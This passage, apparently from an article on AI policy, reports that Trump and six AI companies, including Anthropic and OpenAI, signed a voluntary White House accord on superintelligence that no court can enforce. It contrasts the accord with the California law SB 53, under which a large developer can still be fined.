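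On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". Kwon had cited the White House's voluntary commitments of 2023 as a sign of federal progress, and three years later the companies had signed another set. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. A large developer that broke its published framework could still be fined under SB 53.
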